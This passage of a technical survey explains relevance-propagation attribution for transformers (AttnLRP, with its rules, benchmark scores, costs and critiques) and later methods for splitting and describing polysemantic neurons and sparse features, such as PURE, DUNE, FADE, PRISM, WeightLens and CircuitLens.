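AttnLRP lets relevance flow into the attention weights as well. For example, an attention weight of 0.5 times a value of 8 gives a product of 4, which might have relevance 4. If the rule treats the value as fixed, the attention weight gets all 4. If it treats the attention weight as fixed, the value gets all 4. Doing both assigns 8 in total, which doubles the relevance. If all the relevance passed through ten such products in a row, the total would grow 1,024-fold.

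Achtibat and colleagues therefore give each factor half. More generally, each of the *N* factors of a product gets an equal share:

$$R_{i}=\frac{1}{N}\,R_{\text{product}}$$

AttnLRP supports the equal split with Shapley values, an idea from game theory that credits each participant with its average contribution over all the orders in which participants could join. Suppose an attention weight and a value multiply to 4, and both start at zero. If the attention weight joins first, the product stays at 0 until the value joins, and the value gets credit for the full 4. In the opposite order, the attention weight gets the 4, so each factor averages 2. The split is equal whatever the factors' sizes, because the product is zero when either is missing.

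A real attention output is a sum of such products, so AttnLRP first divides the relevance among the products with the basic rule and then halves each share. For the attention weight that token *j* puts on token *i*, this gives

$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R(O_{jp})}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}$$

where *p* runs over the entries of the value vector. Suppose a token puts weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on two other tokens, whose values are both 4. The products are 3 and 1. If the output has relevance 8, the products receive 6 and 2, so the attention weights get 3 and 1 and the values also get 3 and 1. The shares add up to 8.

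Equal splitting gives different explanations of the same function depending on how a programmer writes the product. For *a* × *b* × *c* with relevance 12, a three-way split gives 4 to each factor. If the code first computes *a* × *b* and then multiplies by *c*, the rule gives 6 to *c* and 3 to each of the others.

### A softmax rule that keeps some relevance back

For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function near the current input with a straight line plus a constant:

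$$f_j(x)=\sum_i J_{ji}\,x_i+\tilde b_j$$

*J<sub>ji</sub>* is the rate at which output *j* changes with input *i*, and the constant *b̃<sub>j</sub>* is whatever the inputs don't account for. Each input gets relevance in proportion to *J<sub>ji</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*, and the constant keeps the rest. For the softmax this works out to

$$R(x_i)=x_i\Bigl(R(s_i)-s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Bigr)$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is a score and *s<sub>i</sub>* the attention weight that comes out. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If only the larger weight has relevance, say 4, the score of 2 gets 2 × (4 − 0.88 × 4), or about 0.95. The score of 0 gets nothing. This is why the rule is stable, since a zero score never has relevance for the next step to divide by zero.

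The other 3.05 stays with the constant. Bach and colleagues had treated the fixed offsets in ordinary layers as extra neurons that can hold relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues do the same here, so by their accounting no relevance is lost. But the heatmap shows only the relevance that reaches the words. For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues gave up strict conservation, which Ali and colleagues had insisted on, for stability.

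The constant also absorbs nearly all the relevance when one weight is close to 1, because small changes in the scores then hardly affect the output. This does limited damage inside attention, since half the relevance still flows through the values. But it could block the flow entirely at the end of the model, where another softmax turns scores into word probabilities. Achtibat and colleagues avoid this by explaining a word's raw score instead of its probability.

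For the normalisation layers they keep the earlier solution and show that it also follows from a Taylor expansion, this time around zero.

| Operation | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No relevance passes through | Scores get a share, a constant keeps the rest |
| Attention weights times values | All relevance to the values | Half to the weights, half to the values |
| Normalisation | Relevance passes unchanged | Relevance passes unchanged |

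Activation functions such as ReLU have one input and one output, so in AttnLRP they pass relevance on unchanged too.

### One modified backward pass

The rules look like a lot of bookkeeping, but most of it cancels. Each rule divides a neuron's relevance by its activation before passing it on, so a program can simply keep track of relevance per unit of activation. This quantity flows backwards almost exactly as a gradient does. The relevance of an input is then

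$$R(x)=x\odot\widetilde{\nabla}_x z$$

where *z* is the output to explain, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the tilde marks a gradient with a few altered steps. At a product, the program halves the gradient. At a normalisation layer, it holds the divisor constant. At an activation function, it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. The softmax needs no change at all, because its rule is the ordinary gradient in another form. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this formulation and describes it as equivalent to the ε-rule up to a rescaling in each layer.

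AttnLRP is therefore closely related to multiplying the input by the gradient, an old method that takes little compute but performs badly on deep networks. Any advantage AttnLRP has over that method must come from the steps it alters.

Vision transformers, which read an image as a sequence of patches, needed one more alteration. Gradients in these models are noisy, and the basic rule inherits the noise, so Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule in the layers outside attention. For a neuron with a positive sum, the rule is

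$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j+\gamma\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}\,R_j$$

where *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the contribution of input *i* to neuron *j*, *z<sub>j</sub>* is the sum of these contributions, and the plus sign keeps only positive ones. In the earlier example with contributions of 3 and −1 and a relevance of 8, the basic rule gave 12 and −4. With γ at 0.25, the shares are about 10.9 and −2.9, which still add up to 8 but are less extreme. The language models showed no visible noise, and there the basic rule with a small ε was enough. Achtibat and colleagues had to search for good values of γ and warn that other vision models may need different ones.

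### Tests on four kinds of model

The main test measures input faithfulness. Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from a text one by one, by setting their embeddings (the vectors that enter the model) to zero, and recorded the output score. They did this once with the most relevant tokens first and once with the least relevant first. The result is the area between the two curves:

$$\Delta A=A_{\text{least first}}-A_{\text{most first}},\qquad A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}f_j(x^{k})$$

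Here *x<sup>k</sup>* is the input after *k* removals. For a text of three words, suppose the model's score falls from 8 to 7 to 5 when the least relevant words are removed first, and from 8 to 3 to 1 when the most relevant are removed first. The averages are 6.7 and 4, so the heatmap's score is the difference, 2.7. A random ranking scores about 0. Using both orders makes the measure less sensitive to the choice of replacement value, although a text with zeroed embeddings is still unlike the model's training data.

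They ran this test on LLaMa 2-7b with 4,000 samples, both for predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles and for classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. For images they used ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, with 3,200 ImageNet photos.

A separate test used question answering with Mixtral 8x7b, which sends each token to a few of several expert sub-networks, and Flan-T5-XL, which has separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. The SQuAD v2 dataset marks where the answer appears in a passage, so researchers can count how often the most relevant token lies inside the answer. This assumes that a model relies only on the answer itself. Achtibat and colleagues admit that the assumption isn't quite true but consider it good enough to show a trend.

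| Method | ViT-B-16, images | LLaMa 2, reviews | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% | 3% |
| Input times gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
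| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, and the version in the table scales them by their gradients. The comparison also included SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, KernelSHAP (on images only, because it needs so much computation) and AtMan, which suppresses one token at a time inside the attention layers.

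AttnLRP had the best faithfulness score in every test. On question answering, it tied with gradient-weighted rollout for Flan-T5. For Mixtral, it lost to AtMan on a stricter measure, the overlap between the whole highlighted region and the marked answer, scoring 0.72 against AtMan's 0.83. Input times gradient is very similar in form to AttnLRP but scored very low, which also shows how much AttnLRP's altered steps matter.

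In one Mixtral example where the correct answer was "France", AttnLRP highlighted "France", while the version with constant weights highlighted "Normandy" most strongly. In another, LLaMa 2 had to continue a sentence about how high a 1922 expedition climbed on Mount Everest. AttnLRP gave the most relevance to the correct number in the passage, while the version with constant weights gave much of the relevance to the start-of-text marker.

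### Which rules produced the gain

Another experiment replaced the constant-weight rules with AttnLRP's rules one layer type at a time. Besides attention, the relevant types are the gated MLP layers in LLaMa 2 and Mixtral, which multiply one set of activations by another, and Mixtral's routing layers, which use a softmax to choose which experts process a token.

| Layers with AttnLRP's rules | LLaMa 2, reviews | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions |
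|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 70% |
| Attention and gated MLP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 78% |
| Attention, gated MLP and routing | no such layer | no such layer | 96% |

Despite the method's name, the gated MLP layers accounted for almost half of the gain on Wikipedia and more than half on film reviews. For Mixtral, the routing layers contributed nearly as much as attention. On Flan-T5, which has neither gated MLP nor routing layers, AttnLRP improved on constant weights by only about three percentage points.

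Ali and colleagues had not discussed gated or routing layers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended the constant-weight idea to them by analogy. This weakens the comparison a little, because part of AttnLRP's lead is over an extension that its own developers wrote. The rise from attention alone is a fairer test of the two original ideas, and it is still substantial, going from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia.

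For images, nearly all of the improvement came from the γ-rule. With the basic rule, AttnLRP scored 2.79 on ViT-B-16, only slightly more than the 2.53 for constant weights. With the γ-rule, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the constant-weight version 6.06. The gaps were similarly small on two larger vision transformers, where AttnLRP scored 7.17 and 6.06 and the constant-weight version scored 6.97 and 5.99. Achtibat and colleagues recommend blocking the softmax in vision models when speed matters.

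All these numbers come from the team that designed the method. But the team tuned the settings of several competing methods on a subset of the data, a step missing from many such comparisons. It left out two older LRP variants because they were numerically unstable in preliminary runs.

### What it costs to run

A perturbation method that removes one token at a time needs one forward pass per token, so a 4,096-token text needs about 4,096 passes. AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the text's length. This count includes checkpointing, which stores only some activations during the forward pass and recomputes the others during the backward pass.

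AttnLRP's main weakness is its memory use. With checkpointing, memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers, whereas perturbation needs only as much memory as a forward pass. Achtibat and colleagues tested both on a machine with four graphics cards and 160 GB of graphics memory in total. For LLaMa 2-70b, AttnLRP ran out of memory before it reached the full context of 4,096 tokens, while perturbation could still process all of it, though slowly.

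AttnLRP also needs the model's weights and activations. Outsiders can't apply it to a model that they can reach only through a company's interface.

### From "Arctic" to "candy store"

Achtibat and colleagues also ranked hidden neurons by relevance, as CRP had done with channels, this time in Phi-1.5, a small language model. They looked at neurons in the MLP layers, which earlier researchers had linked to factual knowledge, and proceeded as follows:

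1. Run AttnLRP from the predicted word and rank the neurons by relevance.
2. Collect the sentences from a set of Wikipedia summaries that activate a high-ranking neuron most.
3. Run AttnLRP again, this time from the neuron's own activation, to highlight the words in those sentences that excite it.
4. Read off which words the neuron makes more likely. When such a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and comparing this vector with the model's vocabulary gives a list of words.

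Steps 2 and 3 show what activates the neuron, and step 4 shows what it does once active. The CRP work had no counterpart to step 4 and showed a channel's effect only through relevance. But step 2 returns to activation maximisation, although the CRP paper had argued that examples chosen by relevance better show how a model uses a unit.

For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic". Neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out. Its top sentences were about cold, and its vector promoted words for cold places, winter sports and animals of cold regions. For "Children love to eat sugar and", the model predicted "sweets". The most relevant neuron was 5687 in layer 18, whose vector promoted words about candy and temptation.

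The researchers then switched off the cold neuron and strongly amplified the candy neuron while the model completed "Ice bears live in the". The output was "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". In another run, they amplified a neuron that responded to dryness, thirst and sand, and the output was "desert".

Both edits use the same prompt about ice bears. Achtibat and colleagues also show the top ten sentences for three more neurons, which seem to respond to railways, teachers in connection with misconduct, and botanical descriptions, but they don't report editing these neurons. They also don't report a success rate over many prompts or a comparison with edits to other neurons.

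The edits support the labels better than they support the relevance scores. A neuron whose vector favours words about candy will push the model towards candy if amplified enough, which confirms the reading of its vector in step 4. The relevance score implies that the cold neuron mattered for "Arctic" in the unedited model. Testing that would require switching off that neuron alone and checking whether "Arctic" loses more probability than it does when other active neurons are off. Both reported edits also amplified a neuron that pushed towards a new answer, so they don't isolate the cold neuron's effect.

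The demonstration also makes little use of AttnLRP's main innovation. The new rules make it possible for the first time to score the neurons behind queries and keys, but the 2024 experiments edit only neurons in MLP layers, which receive relevance even when attention weights are treated as constants.

Each neuron shown appears to have one clear topic, and Achtibat and colleagues describe "remarkable disentanglement". The ten strongest examples are limited evidence for that, since a polysemantic neuron can appear to have a single topic at its highest activations and respond to other things at moderate ones. Achtibat and colleagues leave the degree of disentanglement to future work.

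### The LXT library and sparse features

The team released its code as LXT (LRP-eXplains-Transformers) and promotes it as a way to label neurons and sparse autoencoder features, and to steer a model's output.

In principle, relevance extends easily to sparse features. An activation equals the sum of its active features plus the autoencoder's error, so the basic rule can give each a share of the relevance. The error's share would show how much of the prediction depends on what the autoencoder missed.

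The AttnLRP paper includes no experiments with sparse autoencoders, so its evidence about sparse features is only an analogy with a handful of neurons. A proper test would be to switch off high-relevance features over many prompts and compare the effect with switching off equally active low-relevance features.

### Disputes over the rules in 2025

Arras and colleagues point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) that early implementations of the rules from Ali and colleagues used LRP only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the activation functions in the MLP blocks. A poor score for LRP in an older comparison may therefore reflect incomplete code more than whether attention weights were treated as constant. AttnLRP had already included a rule for activation functions, and Arras and colleagues state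 the same rule.

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP for transformers has lacked positional attribution. A transformer needs word order to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Some models add a vector for the position to the vector for the word. Each vector then has its own share of the relevance, and a heatmap with one number per word either drops the position's share or credits it to the word.

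Other models, including LLaMa 2, rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If the backward pass treats the rotation as a fixed linear step, all the relevance goes to the query and key and none to the position. If it treats the attention weights as constant, relevance never reaches the rotation. Achtibat and colleagues give no separate rule for position. Their tests could not have exposed this gap, because zeroing a token's embedding doesn't test whether the model relied on the token's position.

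In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), Weiqiu You, Siqi Zeng and colleagues compare relevance with leave-one-out, a more direct measure of importance that removes one input, reruns the model and records how much the output changes. The two methods agree for a plain sum. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1, removing each in turn lowers the output by 3 and 1, and LRP assigns the same numbers.

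For a product, LRP and leave-one-out can't agree as long as relevance is conserved. If *a* and *b* are 2 and *c* is 3, the output *a* × *b* + *c* is 7. Removing *a* or *b* lowers it by 4, and removing *c* lowers it by 3. LRP splits the product's relevance equally, giving 2 each to *a* and *b*, and 3 to *c*. Leave-one-out ranks *a* and *b* above *c*, while LRP ranks *c* first. The leave-one-out effects add up to 11, more than the output, because removing either factor removes the whole product.

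Both answers are valid because the methods measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of losing one input while everything else stays, and LRP divides up a fixed total. But people often read a heatmap as a prediction of what would happen if a word were missing, and for that purpose the mismatch is a defect. It is also common, because attention contains many multiplications. The best available response to this objection comes from the 2024 tests, in which AttnLRP predicted the effect of removing many tokens in order better than its competitors did. However, those tests evaluate whole rankings, and a method can do well on them while misjudging single words.

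A more practical problem is that new kinds of model bring new kinds of layer, such as Mixtral's routing layers, and someone has to find a rule for each and attach it in the right place. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which is meant to work for any model. Deep-learning software records every elementary operation of a forward pass in a graph so that it can compute gradients later. DynamicLRP walks backwards through this graph and distributes relevance at each operation. It normally waits until an operation has received relevance from everything that used its result. If an operation can't distribute its relevance immediately, the algorithm stores a "promise", a record of how to redo the operation and distribute its relevance, and carries it out later. The rules therefore apply to basic operations, which most architectures share, rather than to named layers, but the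 method doesn't settle which rule is right for a product or a softmax.

### AttnLRP in 2026

By 2026 researchers were using AttnLRP for purposes other than heatmaps over text. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* applies it to models that forecast time series. It averages the absolute relevance of each input over many samples and uses the result in place of the average squared gradient. Taking absolute values discards the signs and breaks the conservation that motivated the rules, so AttnLRP serves here as a better-behaved gradient. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for scoring the components of a model, cites both AttnLRP and RelP, the TU Berlin/BIFOLD team's method for finding circuits with propagation rules.

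The choice between the two Berlin solutions remains open. AttnLRP has the better published scores on language models, and only it explains the attention weights. Treating attention weights as constant is simpler, conserves relevance strictly and does almost as well on standard vision transformers. The 2024 scores come from models such as LLaMa 2 and Mixtral, and they are a poor guide to newer architectures because the gap between the two solutions varied so much with layer type.

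## 2024 to 2026: from splitting neurons to describing sparse features

CRP can show how much a channel contributed to a prediction, but if the channel responds to two unrelated things, a person still has to work out which one applied. In April 2024 the Fraunhofer HHI team proposed splitting such a neuron into several, each with one meaning (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024). Their paper, *PURE*, names mechanistic interpretability as its field in the first sentence of the abstract and describes it as a sub-field that recently grew out of explainable AI.

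### One neuron, several circuits

Their hypothesis is that a neuron is polysemantic because several circuits run through it. Suppose a neuron responds both to hairy dogs and to mazes. If each of these features has its own circuit, different neurons in the layer below should drive the neuron in the two cases. PURE looks for such differences in four steps:

1. Collect the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
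2. For each image, use relevance to divide the neuron's activation among the neurons of the layer below. This gives one list of numbers per image.
3. Group the lists with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a preset number of clusters around central points.
4. Treat each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. A new image belongs to the virtual neuron whose central point is closest to the image's own list.

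To divide the activation, Dreyer and colleagues multiply each lower activation by a gradient:

$$R_i = a_i\cdot\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

Here *a<sub>k</sub>* is the activation of the neuron that PURE is splitting, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of a neuron one layer down. In ReLU networks, this amounts to a simple form of LRP that starts from *a<sub>k</sub>* instead of a class score and stops after one layer.

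For example, take a neuron with a weight of 2 from a fur detector, 2 from a detector of maze-like lines, and 0 from a sky detector:

| Image | Activations below (fur, lines, sky) | Neuron's activation | Relevance list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | 3, 0, 0 | 6 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Maze | 0, 3, 0 | 6 | 0, 6, 0 |
| Dog outdoors | 3, 0, 5 | 6 | 6, 0, 0 |

The neuron's activation is 6 every time, so it doesn't distinguish the dogs from the maze. The relevance lists do, and they are identical for the two dogs because the sky had no effect on this neuron. An earlier method by O'Mahony and colleagues instead clusters the activations of the neuron's whole layer. Other neurons in that layer may respond to the sky, which would make the two dog photos look different for a reason unrelated to this neuron.

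### Testing the split on image classifiers

Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of three ResNet image classifiers. They cropped each image to the part that LRP marked as important for the neuron, then measured the similarity of the crops using CLIP, a model that maps similar images to nearby vectors. A good split groups similar crops together and separates dissimilar ones.

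PURE did better on this measure than clustering by activations in all three networks, whether with two, three, four or five clusters. It came close to DINOv2, another image model, which Dreyer and colleagues used as a reference for near-ideal visual sorting. In a second test, distances between PURE's relevance lists matched CLIP's distances more closely than distances between activations did. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but irrelevant aeroplanes and boats in some of the photos skewed the activation method's results.

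The neurons that PURE split included one that responded to both lipstick and wild boar and another that responded to both printed letters and orcas. In ResNet-50, clustering made the crops much more uniform for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in the layer. Two years earlier, the CRP paper had cited the view that polysemantic units are rare in models trained on ImageNet. Most neurons in Dreyer and colleagues' count do look monosemantic, but a few hundred exceptions in one layer are enough to matter.

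Fixing the number of clusters in advance is a weakness. Two clusters can't separate the three meanings that neuron 141 in ResNet-50 seems to have, and a neuron with a single meaning still gets two clusters.

PURE also looks back only one layer. If a lower neuron responds to both dogs and mazes, it can drive the upper neuron in both cases, and the relevance lists will look the same. Tracing the full circuit might separate the two cases, but Dreyer and colleagues leave that to future work.

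CLIP is also an imperfect judge. One neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, although the neuron may be responding to the same feature in both. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether a method should separate what looks different to people or what the model treats as different. Their scores measure how different the images look to people, while the circuit hypothesis is about what the model treats as different. The tests also don't include interventions, such as removing the fur detector's contribution and checking that the neuron stops responding to dogs but still responds to mazes.

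### Splitting neurons or learning a new dictionary

A sparse autoencoder addresses the same problem by learning a new dictionary for the whole layer. PURE leaves the network unchanged and needs no training beyond clustering 100 examples per neuron, but because it treats each neuron separately, it can't combine the parts of a feature that several neurons share. If three neurons each carry part of "dog", PURE may produce three virtual dog neurons, and someone has to notice that they belong together. A sparse autoencoder can learn one entry for all three, though its reconstruction of the layer is imperfect.

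PURE's virtual neurons are also only labels for inputs. PURE assigns a photo of a dog in a maze to one cluster, and the neuron has no separate dog part to switch off. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and TU Darmstadt, criticise PURE for this. Their method, *DUNE*, replaces the virtual neurons with real ones.

DUNE clusters a neuron's inputs much as PURE does, but its algorithm sets the number of clusters automatically. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among new subunits. In the example above, the dog subunit would get the weight of 2 from the fur detector, and the maze subunit would get the weight of 2 from the line detector. If a lower neuron matters about equally to all subunits, each gets an equal share of the weight from that neuron. The shares add up to the original weights, so the subunits always add up to the original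 neuron. For a photo where the fur and line detectors both output 3, each subunit gives 6 and the original neuron gives 12.

| | PURE | DUNE | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it produces | Clusters of inputs for one neuron | Subunits of one neuron | A new dictionary for a layer |
| Preserves the model's output exactly | Yes, the model is unchanged | Yes, the subunits add up | No, reconstruction has errors |
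| Allows edits to one feature | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can combine a feature shared by several neurons | No | No | Yes |

Bağcı and colleagues report that DUNE's units are at least as uniform as those of competing methods, without the loss of accuracy that sparse autoencoders cause. But any division of the weights, even a meaningless one, would avoid that loss, because it follows from the arithmetic. Evidence that the subunits are useful therefore has to come from the uniformity scores and from edits to the subunits.

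PURE's idea also works for language models. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) takes the texts that activate an MLP neuron most, multiplies each of the neuron's inputs by its weight, and clusters the resulting lists. The calculation is nearly the same as in the example, but the lists cover the residual stream instead of a lower layer of neurons. The clustering algorithm merges groups until they are too far apart, so it needs a distance threshold but no preset number of clusters.

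### Four ways for a description to be wrong

A person can look through the image clusters of one neuron, but a language model has far too many neurons for that. Since 2023 researchers have had larger language models read the texts that activate a feature and write a short description of it. Three members of the Fraunhofer HHI team led a project to check such descriptions. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score each one in four ways:

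- Clarity: a language model writes texts based on the description. The score is high if these texts activate the feature more than random texts do.
- Responsiveness: a language model marks which natural texts contain the concept. The score is high if the feature is more active on these than on the others.
- Purity: the score is high if the feature is strongly active only on texts that contain the concept.
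- Faithfulness: researchers change the feature's activation while the model writes. The score is high if the concept appears in more of the output.

FADE's faithfulness measures how well a feature can steer the model towards its description, unlike input faithfulness and circuit faithfulness. If 10% of outputs contain the described concept with the feature switched off, and 28% do at the most effective setting, the score is (0.28 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.2.

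A description can do well on one score and badly on another. For example, one feature responded to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Texts about belts didn't activate it much, so clarity was low, while responsiveness and purity were high. The older type of score that Cunningham and colleagues used, based on predicted activations, missed many such problems. Puri and colleagues found that purity was lower among the 10% of features that did best on that type of score than in the whole sample.

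They also compared 1,000 MLP neurons from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with features from two public sparse autoencoders for that layer:

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder with 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Autoencoder with 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

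The sparse features were purer than the neurons, as intended, but harder to describe precisely. The larger dictionary scored worse than the smaller one on every measure. Puri and colleagues suspect that it divides concepts so finely that the language model cannot easily describe the differences. The faithfulness gap between neurons and sparse features is harder to interpret because the researchers intervened on them differently. They multiplied a neuron's current activation, which has little effect when that activation is small, but set sparse features relative to their highest observed activation.

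All four scores also depend on a language model as judge or writer, and the faithfulness score can't detect neurons that suppress a concept.

### Several descriptions for one feature

Most methods give each feature one description, even if the feature has several meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025), from TU Berlin/BIFOLD, presents a method that gives each feature five. PRISM takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, spaced evenly over that range. A second model turns each text into a vector that represents its meaning, and k-means sorts the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, then describes each cluster from its 20 most activating texts, with the tokens that activated the feature marked.

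Earlier researchers had labelled neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles before nouns. PRISM measures how varied the five descriptions are by computing their average similarity, and low similarity indicates a polysemantic feature.

To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts that match it, then compared the feature's activations on these with those on 1,000 random texts. The main score, AUC, is the chance that a matching text activates the feature more than a random one, so 0.5 means the description is no better than guessing. They tested about 60 features from early, middle and late layers in each of four models. They compared their results with those of GPT-Explain (OpenAI's descriptions from 2023) and Output-Centric,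 a method that also considers a feature's effect on the output.

| Method | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small sparse features | Gemma 2 sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| GPT-Explain | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Output-Centric | – | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the first row, where PRISM has a large lead on neurons. But the best of five attempts has an advantage over a single attempt even if all the descriptions are bad. In their control experiment, which gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, slightly above the 0.64 for GPT-Explain's real descriptions. It is therefore fairer to measure PRISM's gain from 0.65 to 0.85 than from 0.64. The gain is still clear, and it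 supports the view that at least one of the five descriptions is usually good. PRISM's average description is about as good as GPT-Explain's single one.

PRISM had no advantage on sparse features, and Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than sparse features. Their scoring may partly explain this, because they average a feature's activation over a whole text. A sparse feature that responds to one word in a long text will have a low average even if its description is right.

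A low similarity score is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that a feature has many meanings or that its descriptions are bad. For Llama neurons, the five descriptions were often hardly more alike than descriptions picked at random. This could mean that the neurons are very polysemantic, but the average description scored 0.52, close to guessing, so many of the differences may be noise. Kopf and colleagues also found a high correlation between the similarity score and human judgment, but they checked only six features with one annotator, who was a co-author.

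Computing time is a practical limit, since describing one feature takes about nine minutes on one high-end graphics card and a dictionary of 32,000 features would take around 200 days. *NeuronScope* (2026), a later method from outside Berlin, also looks for several meanings per neuron. It splits the texts that activate a neuron into smaller segments and clusters them. Language-model agents then refine the descriptions by checking them against the neuron's activations.

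PURE and PRISM both cluster the inputs that activate a single unit. PRISM groups texts on similar subjects, whereas PURE groups inputs that activate the neuron through the same circuit. PRISM could therefore put recipes and court reports in separate clusters for a feature that responds to the word "the", even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

### WeightLens reads a feature from its weights

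In October 2025, the Fraunhofer HHI team returned to how a feature becomes active, this time in language models. *Circuit Insights*, by Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, presents two methods for transcoder features. WeightLens uses only the model's weights and a few short test runs, while CircuitLens also uses a dataset.

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to in the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream when active. An earlier feature therefore contributes to a later one by

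$$a'\,\bigl(f'_{\text{dec}}\cdot f_{\text{enc}}\bigr)$$

where *a′* is the earlier feature's activation, *f′*<sub>dec</sub> its decoder vector and *f*<sub>enc</sub> the later feature's encoder vector. If the earlier feature has activation 3 and the product in brackets is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5. This has the same form as the contributions in LRP's basic rule, with the bracket as the weight. The bracket is the same for every input, so it can be computed without running the model on any text.

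WeightLens goes through the layers from first to last. For each feature, it collects tokens whose embeddings match the encoder vector unusually well, along with the tokens of earlier features that have unusually strong connections to it. It then runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps those that activate the feature. These tokens form the description, with different forms of a word merged into one. A language model can polish the result, but the scores were similar without it.

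A feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B that responds to forms of the word "all" shows why the indirect connections matter. The tokens that best match its encoder vector are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. But it has a very strong connection from a feature in layer 18 that responds to "all" directly, so WeightLens can take the right word from that feature.

WeightLens fails for features that depend on context. One feature in layer 3 responds to Python code that draws plots with the library matplotlib. WeightLens found a strong connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but discarded these words because they didn't activate the layer 3 feature on their own. It kept "receptor", which activates the feature but leaves out most of what the feature responds to.

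WeightLens produced validated descriptions for only 58.8% of transcoder features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. For Gemma, Golimblevskaia and colleagues used FADE to compare WeightLens with two kinds of description based on activations. One came from the website Neuronpedia and the other from the team's own method, MaxAct*, which gives a language model a sample of the texts that activate a feature most. Averaged over the ten layers tested, clarity was 0.63 for WeightLens, 0.46 for Neuronpedia and 0.50 for MaxAct*. WeightLens was also slightly ahead on responsiveness, but its purity was only 0.54, against 0.65 for Neuronpedia and 0.67 for MaxAct*, because it does not capture what a feature does in context.

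These results are good for a method that doesn't need a dataset or a language model, but they mostly cover the easier features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that for features whose weights gave no usable description, the activation-based descriptions were also poor.

### CircuitLens groups texts by circuit

CircuitLens is for features that depend on context. It samples 100 texts across a feature's whole range of activations and traces which attention heads, earlier tokens and earlier features contributed most in each. To do this, it treats attention weights, normalisation and activation functions as constants for the given input. Ali and colleagues had made a similar simplification for LRP in 2022, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues took theirs from recent circuit-tracing research.

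A language model then sees only the tokens that mattered in each text. One feature in layer 21 activates on words such as "on", which isn't very informative. CircuitLens also checks which of the next tokens a feature helped to produce, and for this one they formed phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

Before the language model describes the texts, CircuitLens groups them by circuit. Each text has a set of contributing features and attention heads, and the similarity of two texts is the number of contributors they share divided by the number of distinct contributors across both. If one text has contributors A, B and C and another has B, C and D, they share two of four, so their similarity is 0.5. A clustering algorithm groups similar texts without a preset number of clusters. The language model describes each cluster and then combines the descriptions into one.

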